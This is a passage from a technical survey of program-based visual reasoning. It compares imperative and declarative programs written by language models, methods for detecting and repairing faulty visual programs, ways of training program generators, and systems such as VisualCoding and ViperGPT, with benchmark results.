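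The fine-tuned VLM did very well on pictures like those in its training set, but it had not learned a rule that it could apply to seven objects. This result depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with InternVL3.5-8B, the fine-tuned VLM scored 97.7% on the colour task with seven objects, almost the same as VLC, but only 53.6% on XOR.

VLC's accuracy held up much better on the colour task than on XOR, although its circuit always applies the right rule. The reason is that the tasks differ in how much damage a perception error does:

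- In addition, changing one digit always changes the sum. Two errors can cancel, but this almost never happened. With seven-digit numbers, the VLM read everything correctly in 52.06% of the pictures, and VLC's accuracy was also 52.06%.
- In XOR, one misread digit always reverses the answer, but a second error reverses it back. The VLM read all seven digits correctly in 48.8% of the pictures, and VLC got 60.3% right.
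- In the colour task, two objects of the same shape with different colours are enough to make the answer "false". If the picture contains a red, a blue and a yellow square, misreading the red one as blue still leaves two squares that differ. The VLM read all seven objects correctly in only 62.4% of the pictures, but VLC got 92.2% right.

The answer was still right for about four out of five colour-task pictures with at least one perception error. An error is least likely to change the answer when several pairs of objects already break the rule. But if all the squares are red, all the circles blue and all the triangles yellow, misreading the colour of one square changes the answer from "true" to "false".

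ViperGPT's poor results on addition are weak evidence that a circuit reasons better than Python code. GPT-4o wrote one program for each of the three tasks, and Chen and colleagues found all three correct. They attribute the poor results to the detector, which failed to find the individual digits in the addition pictures. On the colour task, where the same detector worked well, ViperGPT was slightly ahead of VLC with three and five objects.

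VLC shows the VLM five worked examples and asks for both numbers at once, without using a detector. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of getting facts from a picture, by finding and cropping each object or by asking about the whole image. Asking once is also faster, as VLC took 202 seconds for the three-digit addition test and ViperGPT took 2,106.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of program style alone. For XOR, they replaced the circuit with a few lines of Python and left the perception step unchanged. Accuracy was nearly identical because both versions compute the same function from the same digits. Style can't affect the answer once the rule and the facts are fixed, so any real difference must come from writing the program or from how it obtains and uses uncertain facts.

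Writing the rule is difficult for a small model. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B translate five English wordings of each rule into Boolean formulas. The formulas gave the right output for 80% of the possible inputs in the XOR task, 45% in the colour task and 0.5% in addition. Another small model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote incorrect Python for addition and the colour task. However, a language's level of abstraction can matter as much as its style. The Boolean formulas for addition have to carry bits from one column to the next, while a Python program can use `+`.

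Separating perception from the rule also changed the effect of training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model to recognise digits instead of giving final answers, using only three-digit pictures, VLC's accuracy on XOR with seven digits rose from 60.3% to 83.8%.

### Outside visual questions: arithmetic, logic and search

Tests on text problems can hold more factors constant because they need no vision models. Their results may not transfer directly to images, where uncertain perception causes many of the errors.

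Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, compared imperative and declarative programs written by the same language model, Codex, from the same worked problems. Suppose that Ann and Bo have 30 marbles together, and Ann has six more than Bo. A declarative program states both facts and names the unknown:

```
a + b == 30
a == b + 6
solve(b)
```

An imperative program might be `b = (30 - 6) / 2`. It is shorter than the declarative version, but the language model has to do the algebra before writing it instead of leaving the algebra to the solver Z3.

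On school arithmetic problems whose solutions involve systems of equations, the declarative programs scored 69.4% and the imperative ones 43.4%. On textbook algebra, they scored 77.5% and 52.3%, respectively. On the full set of school problems, most of which can be worked through in order, the imperative programs scored slightly higher, at 72.7% against 71.8%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the declarative approach helps less when a problem's wording already fits a step-by-step procedure.

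Part of the gain came from writing the equations first. On the system-of-equations problems, Codex scored 46.5% when it reasoned in words from the start, 54.5% when it wrote the equations and then solved them in words, and 69.4% when it wrote the equations and Z3 solved them.

The two kinds of program also fail differently. The table shows the percentage of all problems in each of two test sets that had each outcome. The problems in the second set are questions about how two people in a story are related.

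| Outcome | Equations, imperative | Equations, declarative | Family relations, imperative | Family relations, declarative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 43.3 | 69.4 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Wrong answer | 52.5 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 7.7 |
| Error or time-out | 4.2 | 2.6 | 20.1 | 3.5 |
| Contradictory conditions | – | 2.4 | – | 15.5 |
| More than one solution | – | 5.0 | – | 5.0 |

Z3 can report that a problem has no solution or several, and either result is a sign of a faulty translation. A Python interpreter has no such check, so the imperative programs returned many more wrong answers. On the equation problems, 77.1% of the answers returned by declarative programs were right, compared with 45.2% of those returned by imperative programs.

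Ye and colleagues found that fewer declarative programs than imperative ones ended in an error or time-out, the reverse of what Kamali and Kordjamshidi found for visual questions. One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues had Codex write its conditions in Python syntax, because its training data contained so much Python, whereas LEFT and NAVER use less familiar notations.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the language from that of the style. They had three recent models write programs to solve 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and packing, and tested the programs on 4,577 instances. The models wrote in plain Python, stated constraints through a Python library, or stated constraints in MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. The last two approaches used the same underlying solver. Each cell gives the percentage of instances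 solved correctly, with the percentage of returned answers that were right in brackets.

| Form of the program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative, plain Python | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) | 29.1 (60.9) |
| Declarative, through Python | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) | 43.9 (83.9) |
| Declarative, in MiniZinc | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) | 30.0 (88.8) |

When both styles used Python, the declarative style did better for all three models. With MiniZinc, it did worse than plain Python for two models and about the same for the third. MiniZinc programs returned an answer less often, but the answers they did return were the most reliable. MiniZinc also required the models to write a separate program to format the output, which may account for some of the missing answers. These problems involve large searches, which solvers are built for, while a question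 about ten objects seldom does.

Asking the models to make the search faster brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues found median speed-ups of 3% to 12%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with the Python library dropped from 43.9% to 36.5%. The models sometimes added limits that excluded correct solutions.

Language models can write imperative-style programs even in a declarative language. According to *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), models asked for Prolog without an example tended to write step-by-step code, often skipping steps and getting wrong results. Showing them one declarative example improved accuracy in almost every setting.

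Language models may also solve a problem themselves before they write the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined the reasoning that three models produced before writing 2,000 programs for scheduling, logic puzzles and planning. In 85% of cases, the model had begun trying out or ruling out solutions. On all four test sets, this took up 3 to 20 percentage points more of the reasoning for Python than for the declarative languages, where a planner or solver does the search and the model has less of it to design.

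Most programs recomputed the answer that the model had already worked out, so the extra reasoning was wasted. But 47 programs just printed that answer. In the 19 of these cases where Amonkar and colleagues could establish that the model's answer was wrong, the program was wrong too. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders until the program ran removed 97% of this behaviour without reducing accuracy.

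A program generator that can't see the image can't work out the colour of a sphere in advance, so it has to write a program that determines it. If the generator can also see the image, it might write the answer directly into the program.

The models wrote their Z3 constraints in Python, but the familiar syntax didn't always prevent crashes. Many of Qwen3.8-27B's programs failed because they called Z3 functions that don't exist.

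### Outside visual questions: scene layouts and robots

*Imperative vs. Declarative Programming Paradigms for Open-Universe Scene Generation* (Gumin, Ganeshan and colleagues, 2025) found that imperative programs did better than declarative ones when a language model arranges objects in a 3D scene. An imperative program places each object relative to those already there, for example by setting a chair 10 centimetres from a table. A declarative program lists relations such as "adjacent" and "facing", and a solver chooses the positions.

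Ten students, divided into two groups, compared pairs of layouts for 70 descriptions. The majority preferred the imperative layout in 82.9% of the comparisons with one declarative system and 94.3% of those with another, Holodeck. In the first comparison, the majority preferred it more often for large scenes (90.5%) than for small ones (71.4%). Rows of seats or columns are easy to write as a loop, but a fixed list of relations may not include one that describes the pattern.

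Both languages in the first comparison were embedded in Python, so unfamiliar syntax was less of a handicap than for LEFT or NAVER. However, only the imperative system had an error-correction step, which changes one number at a time to reduce overlaps and keep objects inside the room. This step lowered the average error score from 17.6 to 2.1. Gumin and colleagues did not have the students judge uncorrected imperative layouts. Because the correction searches for values that meet conditions, the winning system was partly declarative in how it worked.

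They also argue that declarative mistakes are hard to diagnose because they appear only after the solver has finished. Whether a mistake is visible depends on how strictly the solver treats the conditions, and declarative systems can be strict or lenient. Z3 gives useful warnings because it must satisfy every condition, so a contradiction leaves it without a solution. The layout solver searches for the best compromise and returns a scene even if some relations are impossible to satisfy. In visual question answering, clingo can return no answer, as Z3 can, while a graded executor such as LEFT's still produces a score.

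Language models' preference for imperative code can be corrected. Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026), in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.6 program a humanoid robot to greet visitors and to guard a location. Claude was supposed to write the behaviour in Playful, a language of rules that the robot checks continuously, and to use Python only for basic sensing and movement. It always had a description of the language and a tutorial. In one of the two conditions, it also had a page of design guidelines from an expert, such as keeping all decisions visible in the script.

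Claude wrote working programs both with and without the guidelines, but organised them differently. Without the guidelines, about half of the conditions, priorities and other pieces of logic were in Python. With them, the Playful scripts contained four times as many of these pieces as the Python code. The guidelines also made the code easier to reuse, with 61% of the Python code behind the guard behaviour coming from the greeting behaviour, compared with 15% without them.

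Berenz and colleagues tested only two behaviours on one robot. Both versions worked, so their counts measure how well the programs were organised. Still, together with the Prolog result, these counts suggest that some of the observed weakness in declarative programming comes from prompts that don't explain what a good declarative program looks like.

### The trade-off by criterion

In the table, "measured" means that the cell rests on an experiment, and "argued" means that it rests on reasoning or individual examples.

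| Criterion | Imperative programs | Declarative programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of generation | Python is familiar, but crashes depend on the task: 95% of ViperGPT's programs ran on CLEVR-Humans and 49% on Ref-Adv (measured) | 64% to 70% ran in first-order logic and 23% in ProbLog; on search problems, constraints written through Python worked better than MiniZinc (measured) |
| Range of questions | Any procedure that Python can express, such as counting distinct shapes (argued) | Only what the language can express, but finding a route or solving equations needs no written procedure (argued) |
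| When choices are fixed | While the program runs, often at the first match in a list (argued) | After the solver or graded operators have combined the conditions (argued) |
| Trainability | Crisp decisions block gradients, but VisProg improved with training once it kept probabilities (measured) | Graded logic can learn concepts from final answers, as the Concept Learner did on CLEVR (measured) |
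| How failure shows | Mostly as ordinary-looking wrong answers: on systems of equations, 52.5% were wrong and 4.2% ended in an error (measured, text only) | A strict solver can report contradictions and ambiguity: on the same problems, 20.6% were wrong and 10.0% got no answer (measured, text only) |

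## Detecting and repairing wrong programs, and reusing good ones

A faulty program doesn't always look as if it has failed. Khan, BG and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, print a program that a language model wrote for the question "Was plastic used to make the empty basket?" With shorter names, it reads:

```
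baskets = patch.find("empty basket")
basket  = baskets[0]
plastic = patch.find("plastic")
return bool_to_yesno(len(plastic) > 0 and len(plastic) == len(baskets))
```

The program answers "yes" if it finds as many plastic things as baskets. If the detector finds no basket, the second line crashes. If the picture shows a wicker basket beside a plastic bottle, the program wrongly answers "yes". If the only plastic thing is the basket, "yes" is right, although the program never checked what the basket is made of.

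A program can also finish without a usable answer. A strict logic solver may find that no answer meets all the conditions, and a Python program may return a crop of the image when the question asks for a word. Different checks catch these failures:

| How the program fails | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| It crashes | The interpreter's error message |
| It gives no usable answer | The solver's report, or a test of the answer's type |
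| It gives a wrong answer | A record of the run, test images, or a VLM's second opinion |
| It gives a right answer for a wrong reason | Test images, or a person reading the code |

A wrong program that gives the right answer is the hardest failure to notice, because checking the answer does not reveal the error. It is also common. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that 33% of correct answers came from incorrect programs. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) manually checked 100 programs that had given right answers in each of four datasets. It found that 13% were wrong for counting questions, 16% for GQA, 19% for RefCOCO and 40% for NLVR, where the only possible answers are true and false.

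The number of possible answers explains much of this variation. Suppose that half of all programs are correct, that the vision models make no mistakes, and that a wrong program hits the right answer with probability g. The share of right answers that come from wrong programs is then

0.5g / (0.5 + 0.5g) = g / (1 + g).

For yes-or-no questions with g = 0.5, this is one third. For an open question with g = 0.05, it is about 5%.

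### Error messages and tests of the answer's form

The simplest repair is to send the error message back to the language model and ask for a new program, as LEFT, NAVER and the loop that restores ASP rules do. The supplement to *ViUniT* (2025) compares this with more informative feedback, the program's results on five test images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on GQA and two sets of yes-or-no questions about whether a caption fits a picture.

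| What the language model receives before rewriting | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| Error message | 37.9 | 43.2 |
| Results on test images | 48.7 | 47.4 |

(The 43.2 is the mean of the three separate scores, because the printed average just repeats the GQA score.)

Error messages added two or three points. They help only when a program crashes, and the new program may run but still be wrong. All these scores are low, partly because the researchers counted every crash as a wrong answer. If they scored each caption and picture separately, random guessing would get about 50% on the two yes-or-no sets.

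A program can run without errors and still return something that can't be an answer to the question. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write short tests of the answer's data type, format and meaning. For "What colour is the bowl?", such tests could require a short text that names a colour. They would reject "yes" or a number, but accept "white" even if the bowl is black. With Llama3-8B as the program generator, the method raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points, to 46.1%.

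### A debugger that reads the run step by step

VDebugger, built by Wu and colleagues, records each line as the interpreter runs it, along with every change in a variable. Two fine-tuned language models, a critic and a refiner, take this record, called an execution trace, as input. The critic estimates the probability that the program is correct and, if it classifies the program as wrong, marks the words or lines at fault. The refiner rewrites only the marked part. The new program then runs, and the cycle can repeat up to three times.

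In one example, the question is whether the skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The trace shows that the variable `colors` holds two different values but the program returned "yes". The critic marks the last line, and the refiner corrects it. The program ran normally, so no error message could have exposed this fault.

Training the two models requires pairs of correct and faulty programs, which Wu and colleagues produced automatically. They generated programs for questions with known answers and treated those that gave the right answer as correct. They then blanked out a random part of each program and had a language model fill the gap. Left alone, the model usually restored the original code, so they sometimes blocked its most probable token and rescaled the rest:

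p′(t) = p(t) / (1 − p(top)) for every other token t

If the model gives `==` a probability of 0.80, `<=` 0.15 and `>` 0.05, blocking `==` makes it choose `<=` with probability 0.75 and `>` with probability 0.25. The result is a plausible mistake. Wu and colleagues kept the altered programs that gave wrong answers. On counting questions, blocking the top token raised the share of successful alterations from 3.7% to 38.9%.

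The table compares VDebugger with two methods that prompt a language model to debug without training it for the task. The scores are averages over six test sets, three evaluated by accuracy and three by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

| Debugging method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| SelfDebug, untrained | 51.4 | 45.6 |
| LDB, untrained, one block of code at a time | 48.7 | 48.3 |
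| VDebugger | 53.6 | 55.5 |

Both untrained methods lowered the average. The drop was small for SelfDebug with the 7B model but more than eight points with the 13B model. One possible reason is that a debugger that reconsiders every program can break a correct one, which can't happen when only crashed programs are rewritten.

VDebugger is better at finding faults than at fixing them. Its critic judged 67% to 81% of programs correctly, depending on the test set, while the refiner fixed 10% to 57% of the incorrect ones. The trace improved the critic's accuracy by 7.7 points on average and the refiner's success rate by one point. VDebugger also increased the time per question by 56%, mainly because the repaired programs have to run again.

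Neither model receives the image, so if the detector misses a skier, the trace may still look consistent. The critic's training data is also flawed, because the programs labelled as correct include those that reached the right answer by luck. The basket program would be labelled correct whenever its answer happened to match.

Studies disagree about how much repairing programs can help. Wu and colleagues attributed 49% to 62% of the errors in three test sets to the program, while Wan and colleagues found very few such errors in VisProg and attributed most errors to the vision models. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with small CodeLlama models, whereas Wan and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to write programs. A stronger generator probably leaves a debugger less to fix. Even so, VDebugger raised the average score for programs written by GPT-3.5 from 54.3 to 56.5.

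### Test images with expected answers

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. For a visual program, the input has to be a picture. Panagopoulou and colleagues generate such tests as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the expected answer. For the basket, one could be "a wicker basket next to a plastic bottle", with the answer "no".
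2. The system picks a varied set. It takes one description for each possible answer, then repeatedly adds the description that differs most from those already chosen.
3. An image generator draws the pictures.
4. The program runs on each picture, and its score is based on how many expected answers it gives.

On the wicker basket, the faulty program finds one basket and one plastic object and returns "yes", so it fails the test. The test exposes the faulty reasoning even if the program answers correctly about the user's own picture. Panagopoulou and colleagues report that the tests reduced by 40% the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons.

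The scores can serve several purposes. The system can choose the best of several programs, refuse to answer if the program fails too many tests, or ask for a new program. For choosing among programs, the *ViUniT* supplement gives these average accuracies in percent:

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| Most common answer of five programs | 43.3 | 45.5 |
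| Best of five programs according to five tests | 48.7 | 50.6 |

Panagopoulou and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.4%, the difference between the last row and the first. But more than half of it comes from having five programs to choose from. The tests added about five points over a simple vote among the same number of programs.

A correct program can also fail a test, because the language model may have given the wrong expected answer, the image generator may have drawn the wrong picture, or the vision models may have misread the picture. The generator that controls where each object goes worked best on questions about position, where placement is especially important.

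Repairing programs can lower measured accuracy. When CodeGemma rewrote its programs a second time, accuracy on GQA fell from 45.8% to 44.4%. According to the supplement, some of the earlier programs may have been right by luck. A wrong program may have reached the right answer without using the vision models, while its corrected version relies on them and can give a wrong answer when they make a mistake.

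### Letting a VLM choose between two answers

If a system contains a capable VLM, it can also run the original question through the VLM and compare the answer with the program's. In NAVER's final check, a VLM accepts or rejects one box at a time. For NePTune, Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested two ways to choose between the program's box and the one the VLM gives when prompted directly.

In the pairwise method, the system draws one box in red and the other in green and asks a VLM which fits the phrase better. This requires an extra call to the VLM but no labelled examples.

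The confidence cut-off requires no further call. It turns the program's scores s for the candidate boxes into weights with a softmax:

w(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The system keeps the program's box if the largest weight reaches a cut-off τ, and otherwise uses the VLM's. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tuned T and τ for each VLM on 500 held-out examples.

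With T = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give the best box a weight of 0.67, so the program's answer is kept. If the second score is 0.70, the weight falls to 0.49 and the VLM's answer replaces it. The weight also depends on the number of boxes. With one box at 0.80 and ten at 0.05, the weight is only 0.31, even though one box scores far higher than the rest. The method may therefore reject good answers in crowded pictures.

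The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on Ref-Adv. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the system kept the program's box.

| VLM | VLM alone | Cut-off | Pairwise | Kept: cut-off | Kept: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.13 | 76.65 | 78.08 | 71.06 | 77.86 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 58.47 | 60.49 | 63.25 | 86.79 | 29.73 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 81.07 | 80.91 | 80.93 | 73.59 | 80.23 |

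Pairwise choice did better than the cut-off with InternVL2.5 and Ovis1.6, and about the same with Qwen2VL, where neither method did better than Qwen2VL used alone. The gain for Ovis1.6 is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists that model at only 30.70% on its own.

With InternVL2.5, NePTune's programs alone scored 71.57%, so the combination, at 78.08%, beat both the programs and the VLM. If the programs and the VLM made independent errors, at least one of them would be right in about 93% of cases. The combination's lower score means that they often fail on the same phrases, that the VLM often picks the wrong box, or both. This check covers only the answer, so it can't detect a program that is right for the wrong reason.

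### Training the program generator from answers alone

Repairs have to start again with every question, whereas training can make the next program better. There is no large collection of correct visual programs to learn from, but many datasets contain questions with correct answers. Khan and colleagues use those answers to train the program generator:

1. CodeLlama-7B writes programs for about 10,000 GQA questions.
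2. Each program runs on its image and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
3. The language model trains on the programs with a reward of 1, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.
4. The improved model writes new programs, and the process repeats.

Accuracy rose by 9% on visual questions, 5% on object detection and 15% on matching images with captions. The trained 7B model did better than GPT-3.5 on all three tasks.

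The model also learned which questions the vision models handle well. To find spoons that are not wooden, the untrained model wrote a program that sent the VLM the question "Is this not made of wood?" for each spoon and kept those with the answer "yes". The logic was right, but the VLM handled the wording poorly. After ten rounds of training, the model's program used the question "Is this a wooden spoon?" and kept those with the answer "no". For the basket, the trained model wrote a program that checks whether the basket itself is plastic.

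Training didn't remove early commitment. The new basket program still uses `[0]` to take the first basket in the list, and the printed programs for doughnuts and meat also take the first item in their lists. If most training pictures contain only one basket, taking the first one earns the full reward.

Rewarding right answers also reinforces programs that are right by luck. ViUniT instead rewards a program for passing generated tests. This needs no labelled answers, and Panagopoulou and colleagues report that it worked better than rewarding right answers. In the supplement, CodeGemma's programs crashed in 4.7% of cases after training with the test reward, compared with 11.7% after training with the right-answer reward. Each round of training with the test reward took about 90 minutes instead of 30, because the programs also had to run on the test images.

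### Training the vision models through a program

Final answers can also be used to train the vision models, as in the version of VisProg that keeps every candidate box. To work out which probabilities to add and multiply, Wan and colleagues turn each program into a probabilistic graph, a diagram of which values depend on which. The nodes are the program's variables and the weights of each vision model, and arrows lead from a model's inputs and weights to its output.

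The system adds up the contributions of the candidate boxes, then combines yes-or-no results using the usual rules for independent probabilities. For example, the probability of "A or B" is 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

One GQA question asks whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The VLM gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 for the laptop. Suppose it gave 0.20 for the chair. The probability of a final "yes" is then 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.44, so the system answers "no". If the correct answer is "yes", training raises both probabilities, because the label doesn't specify which object is plastic. In the experiment, the VLM gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the laptop after training.

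Training raised accuracy on NLVR from 73.6% to 81.2% with the VLM BLIP. The largest gain was on questions about Open Images photographs, where accuracy with InternVL1.5 rose from 40.6% to 85.1%. Part of that gain may come from learning how answers are worded in the dataset.

The method tolerates faulty training programs well. When Wan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training programs for GQA, for instance by changing the inputs to a module, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. With half of the programs corrupted, it fell by 1.1 points.

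Training through programs may also transfer better to new tasks. When Wan and colleagues trained InternVL1.5 on GQA and tested it on Open Images, training through programs raised its accuracy by 4.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 1.7 points. They attribute the larger gain to the smaller questions inside a program, such as what a person is wearing, which recur in many tasks. On GQA itself, however, the VLM scored 64.6% when fine-tuned and used without programs, and 58.0% when trained and used inside them.

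### Turning solved programs into tools

A system can store experience as reusable code as well as in a model's weights. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) describes Transductive Visual Programming (2025), a method for questions about space, as turning programs that have solved a problem into tools that later programs can call. For example, if several programs contain the same lines for comparing the real heights of two objects, a system could store those lines as one tested function. Later programs would be shorter, with fewer places for mistakes. The language model would still have to choose the right tool and write the rest of the program correctly for each question.

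### VisualCoding: one solver for each kind of task

Liu and colleagues go further by keeping a complete program for each task family, a group of questions that the same procedure can answer. Solving jigsaws is one family, and reading a clock in a mirror is another. VisualCoding, published in October 2026, prepares a solver for each family from labelled examples.

Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the solver in Python, using 30 ready-made functions for tasks such as measuring colours, finding shapes and asking a VLM. The system runs the solver on all the family's training examples. Gemini then revises the solver using the results for each example, any error messages, intermediate images, and a list of the examples that the latest version newly solves or no longer solves. The system keeps the best version.

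Even the best solver may work on only some of the pictures. Besides an answer, each solver therefore outputs diagnostics, such as how well the pieces of a jigsaw match. The system uses these to learn a scope rule, which determines when to trust the answer. Let s(i) be 1 if the rule accepts example i and 0 otherwise, and let c(i) be 1 if the solver's answer is right. In the stricter of two modes, the system looks for the rule that

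- accepts as many examples as possible, so that Σ s(i) is as large as possible,
- is right on at least 95% of those it accepts, so that Σ s(i)c(i) / Σ s(i) ≥ 0.95, and
- accepts at least three examples.

Suppose a solver is right on eight of ten training examples, with match strengths from 0.62 to 0.95, and wrong on two, with strengths of 0.31 and 0.44. Accepting all ten answers would give a precision of 80%. The system tries cut-offs halfway between neighbouring strengths, and a cut-off of 0.53 accepts only the eight correct answers. The system also checks this rule by refitting it with one example left out at a time. The second mode allows a precision as low as 50% if the solver clearly beats the agent on the training examples.

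For a new question, VisualCoding runs the solver for that question's family. If the scope rule accepts the answer, VisualCoding returns it without consulting the agent. Otherwise, the agent answers as usual, without seeing the solver's result. For families without a good enough solver, VisualCoding provides written advice based on the agent's earlier attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 2,960 questions from 69 families, including jigsaws, mazes, dice, screenshots of games and abstract patterns. The table gives accuracy in percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The "tool agent" is the same model with vision tools and the ability to write code. XSkill was the best of the competing methods that learn from experience.

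| Test set | Direct answer | Tool agent | XSkill | VisualCoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Bench | 48.9 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| MIRA | 33.3 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| GameQA | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 93.6 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Average | 61.0 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

A few types of question account for much of the gain. On TIR-Bench, VisualCoding answered about 100 more questions correctly than the tool agent, and 72 of them were jigsaws. Accuracy on jigsaws rose from 5% to 95%. A program can compare the edges of all the pieces and search for the best complete layout. Accuracy on visual search stayed at 70%.

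The scope rule can also fail. In MIRA's "puzzle" family, the solver took over all 17 test questions and got four right, while the tool agent got nine. MIRA has only about nine training examples per family, so a rule can look reliable by chance.

#### Reuse with other models

The same solvers helped other models, and the weakest gained most:

| Agent | Tool agent alone | With VisualCoding |
|---|---|---|
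| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.7 | 63.7 |

When a solver takes over, the agent's ability doesn't affect the answer. Liu and colleagues ran the solvers once and reused the stored answers for every agent. Some solvers call a VLM, for instance to read text, so the weaker agents also benefited from that VLM's perception. The researchers used Flash-Lite's training results to decide which families should use a solver for that agent, then reused those decisions for DeepSeek and GPT.

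#### Running the program or handing it to the agent

Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same finished solvers in different forms. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Form | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions based on the program | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| Code that the agent may call or change | 73.2 | 44.9 |
| The program's answer, with the agent giving the final answer | 75.5 | 45.5 |
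| The program's answer, returned directly | 76.3 | 47.1 |

An agent can make mistakes when it follows written instructions. Callable code avoids that problem, but only if the agent calls it. On the mirrored clocks, the agent called the solver for just 10% of the questions, although the solver had answered all of them correctly.

The last two rows differ by only six questions on each benchmark, and each agent answered only once. But across both benchmarks, when the agent had the final say, it turned 17 right answers into wrong ones and corrected five. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

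In a separate test on TIR-Bench, revising the solvers with feedback gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for writing the same number of candidates independently. Developing the solvers without the scope rule, which is used to judge when to trust a program, lowered accuracy to 68.3%, so the rule mattered more than revision.

VisualCoding requires each question to be labelled in advance with its family, and it requires solved examples from that family, about 21 on average in these tests. A benchmark of mazes and jigsaws includes this information, but it is missing when someone asks a single new question about a photograph, so VisualCoding would have no solver to run.

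## What a program adds to a model that can answer directly

Most current program-based systems contain a VLM, called the backbone, that could answer the whole question by itself. Researchers can find out what the program adds by comparing the full system's answers with those the backbone gives when asked directly.

### ViperGPT with modules removed

In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) tested how much of ViperGPT's accuracy came from BLIP-2, the VLM that its programs query. The original system gave the program generator a different selection of functions for each test set. When the researchers gave it the full list every time, ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 on GQA shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, a lead of 11.1 points became a deficit of 3.6.

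They then removed BLIP-2 from the list in one version, and everything except BLIP-2 in another. The table shows accuracy in percent. A-OKVQA tests common sense and ScienceQA tests school science. A language model judged the answers in the three free-form columns, so "riding a horse" could match "horseback riding".

| Version | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA, free-form | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
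|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 asked directly | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT, only BLIP-2 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| ViperGPT, no BLIP-2 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |

When limited to BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 95% of its average accuracy on free-form questions and did better on multiple-choice questions than with all its functions. Its large lead over plain BLIP-2 on A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions may be partly due to the scoring, because a language model matched ViperGPT's answers to the nearest choice but didn't do this for plain BLIP-2.

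Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84% of its free-form accuracy, which suggests that the other modules can largely replace it. But that figure depends on the lenient judge. Under the usual scoring, which compares wording, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 7.7% on OK-VQA and from 39.5% to 4.9% on A-OKVQA. Khandelwal and colleagues checked the judge by hand and found it right in 93% of the cases where the two scoring methods disagreed, but their sample contained no answers from the version without BLIP-2.

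### A faithful record can explain very little

Surís and colleagues present execution as a guarantee that ViperGPT's explanations are faithful, since the steps in the program are the steps that produced the answer. This is true, but a single step can contain nearly all the reasoning. Asked "Has the food this woman is preparing been fried?", the version with only BLIP-2 wrote:

```
return simple_query("Has the food this woman is preparing been fried?")
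```

This is an accurate record of what ran, but it doesn't show how BLIP-2 reached "no". Khandelwal and colleagues found that this version often called BLIP-2 just once. The full system also relied on such calls, and its accuracy on GQA fell sharply when other researchers removed the calls it used as a fallback.

The code at least makes the dependence visible, because a reader can see that the program made one call containing the whole question. But a right answer doesn't show that the steps were sound, since many right answers come from wrong programs.

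### Sub-questions in plain language

Splitting a question into steps doesn't require code. In the survey by Ke and colleagues, a step can be an instruction in words or a symbolic operation. Khandelwal and colleagues compared the two forms by testing Successive Prompting against the programs that could call only BLIP-2. In Successive Prompting, a language model sends BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time and receives the reply before generating the next. It answers the original question once it has enough information.

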